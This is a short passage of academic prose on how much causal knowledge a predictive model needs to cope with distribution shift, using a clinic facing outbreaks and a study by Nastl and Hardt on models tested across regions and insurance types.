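A model that faces a narrower range of shifts can succeed with less causal knowledge. A clinic that faces only outbreaks can adapt with the target-shift correction alone, whatever else it misunderstands about the disease. Nastl and Hardt tested models on new regions and types of insurance, where the models faced only the differences that happened to exist between those groups. Their accuracy there is compatible with the theorem and is little evidence of whether they had learned any causes.
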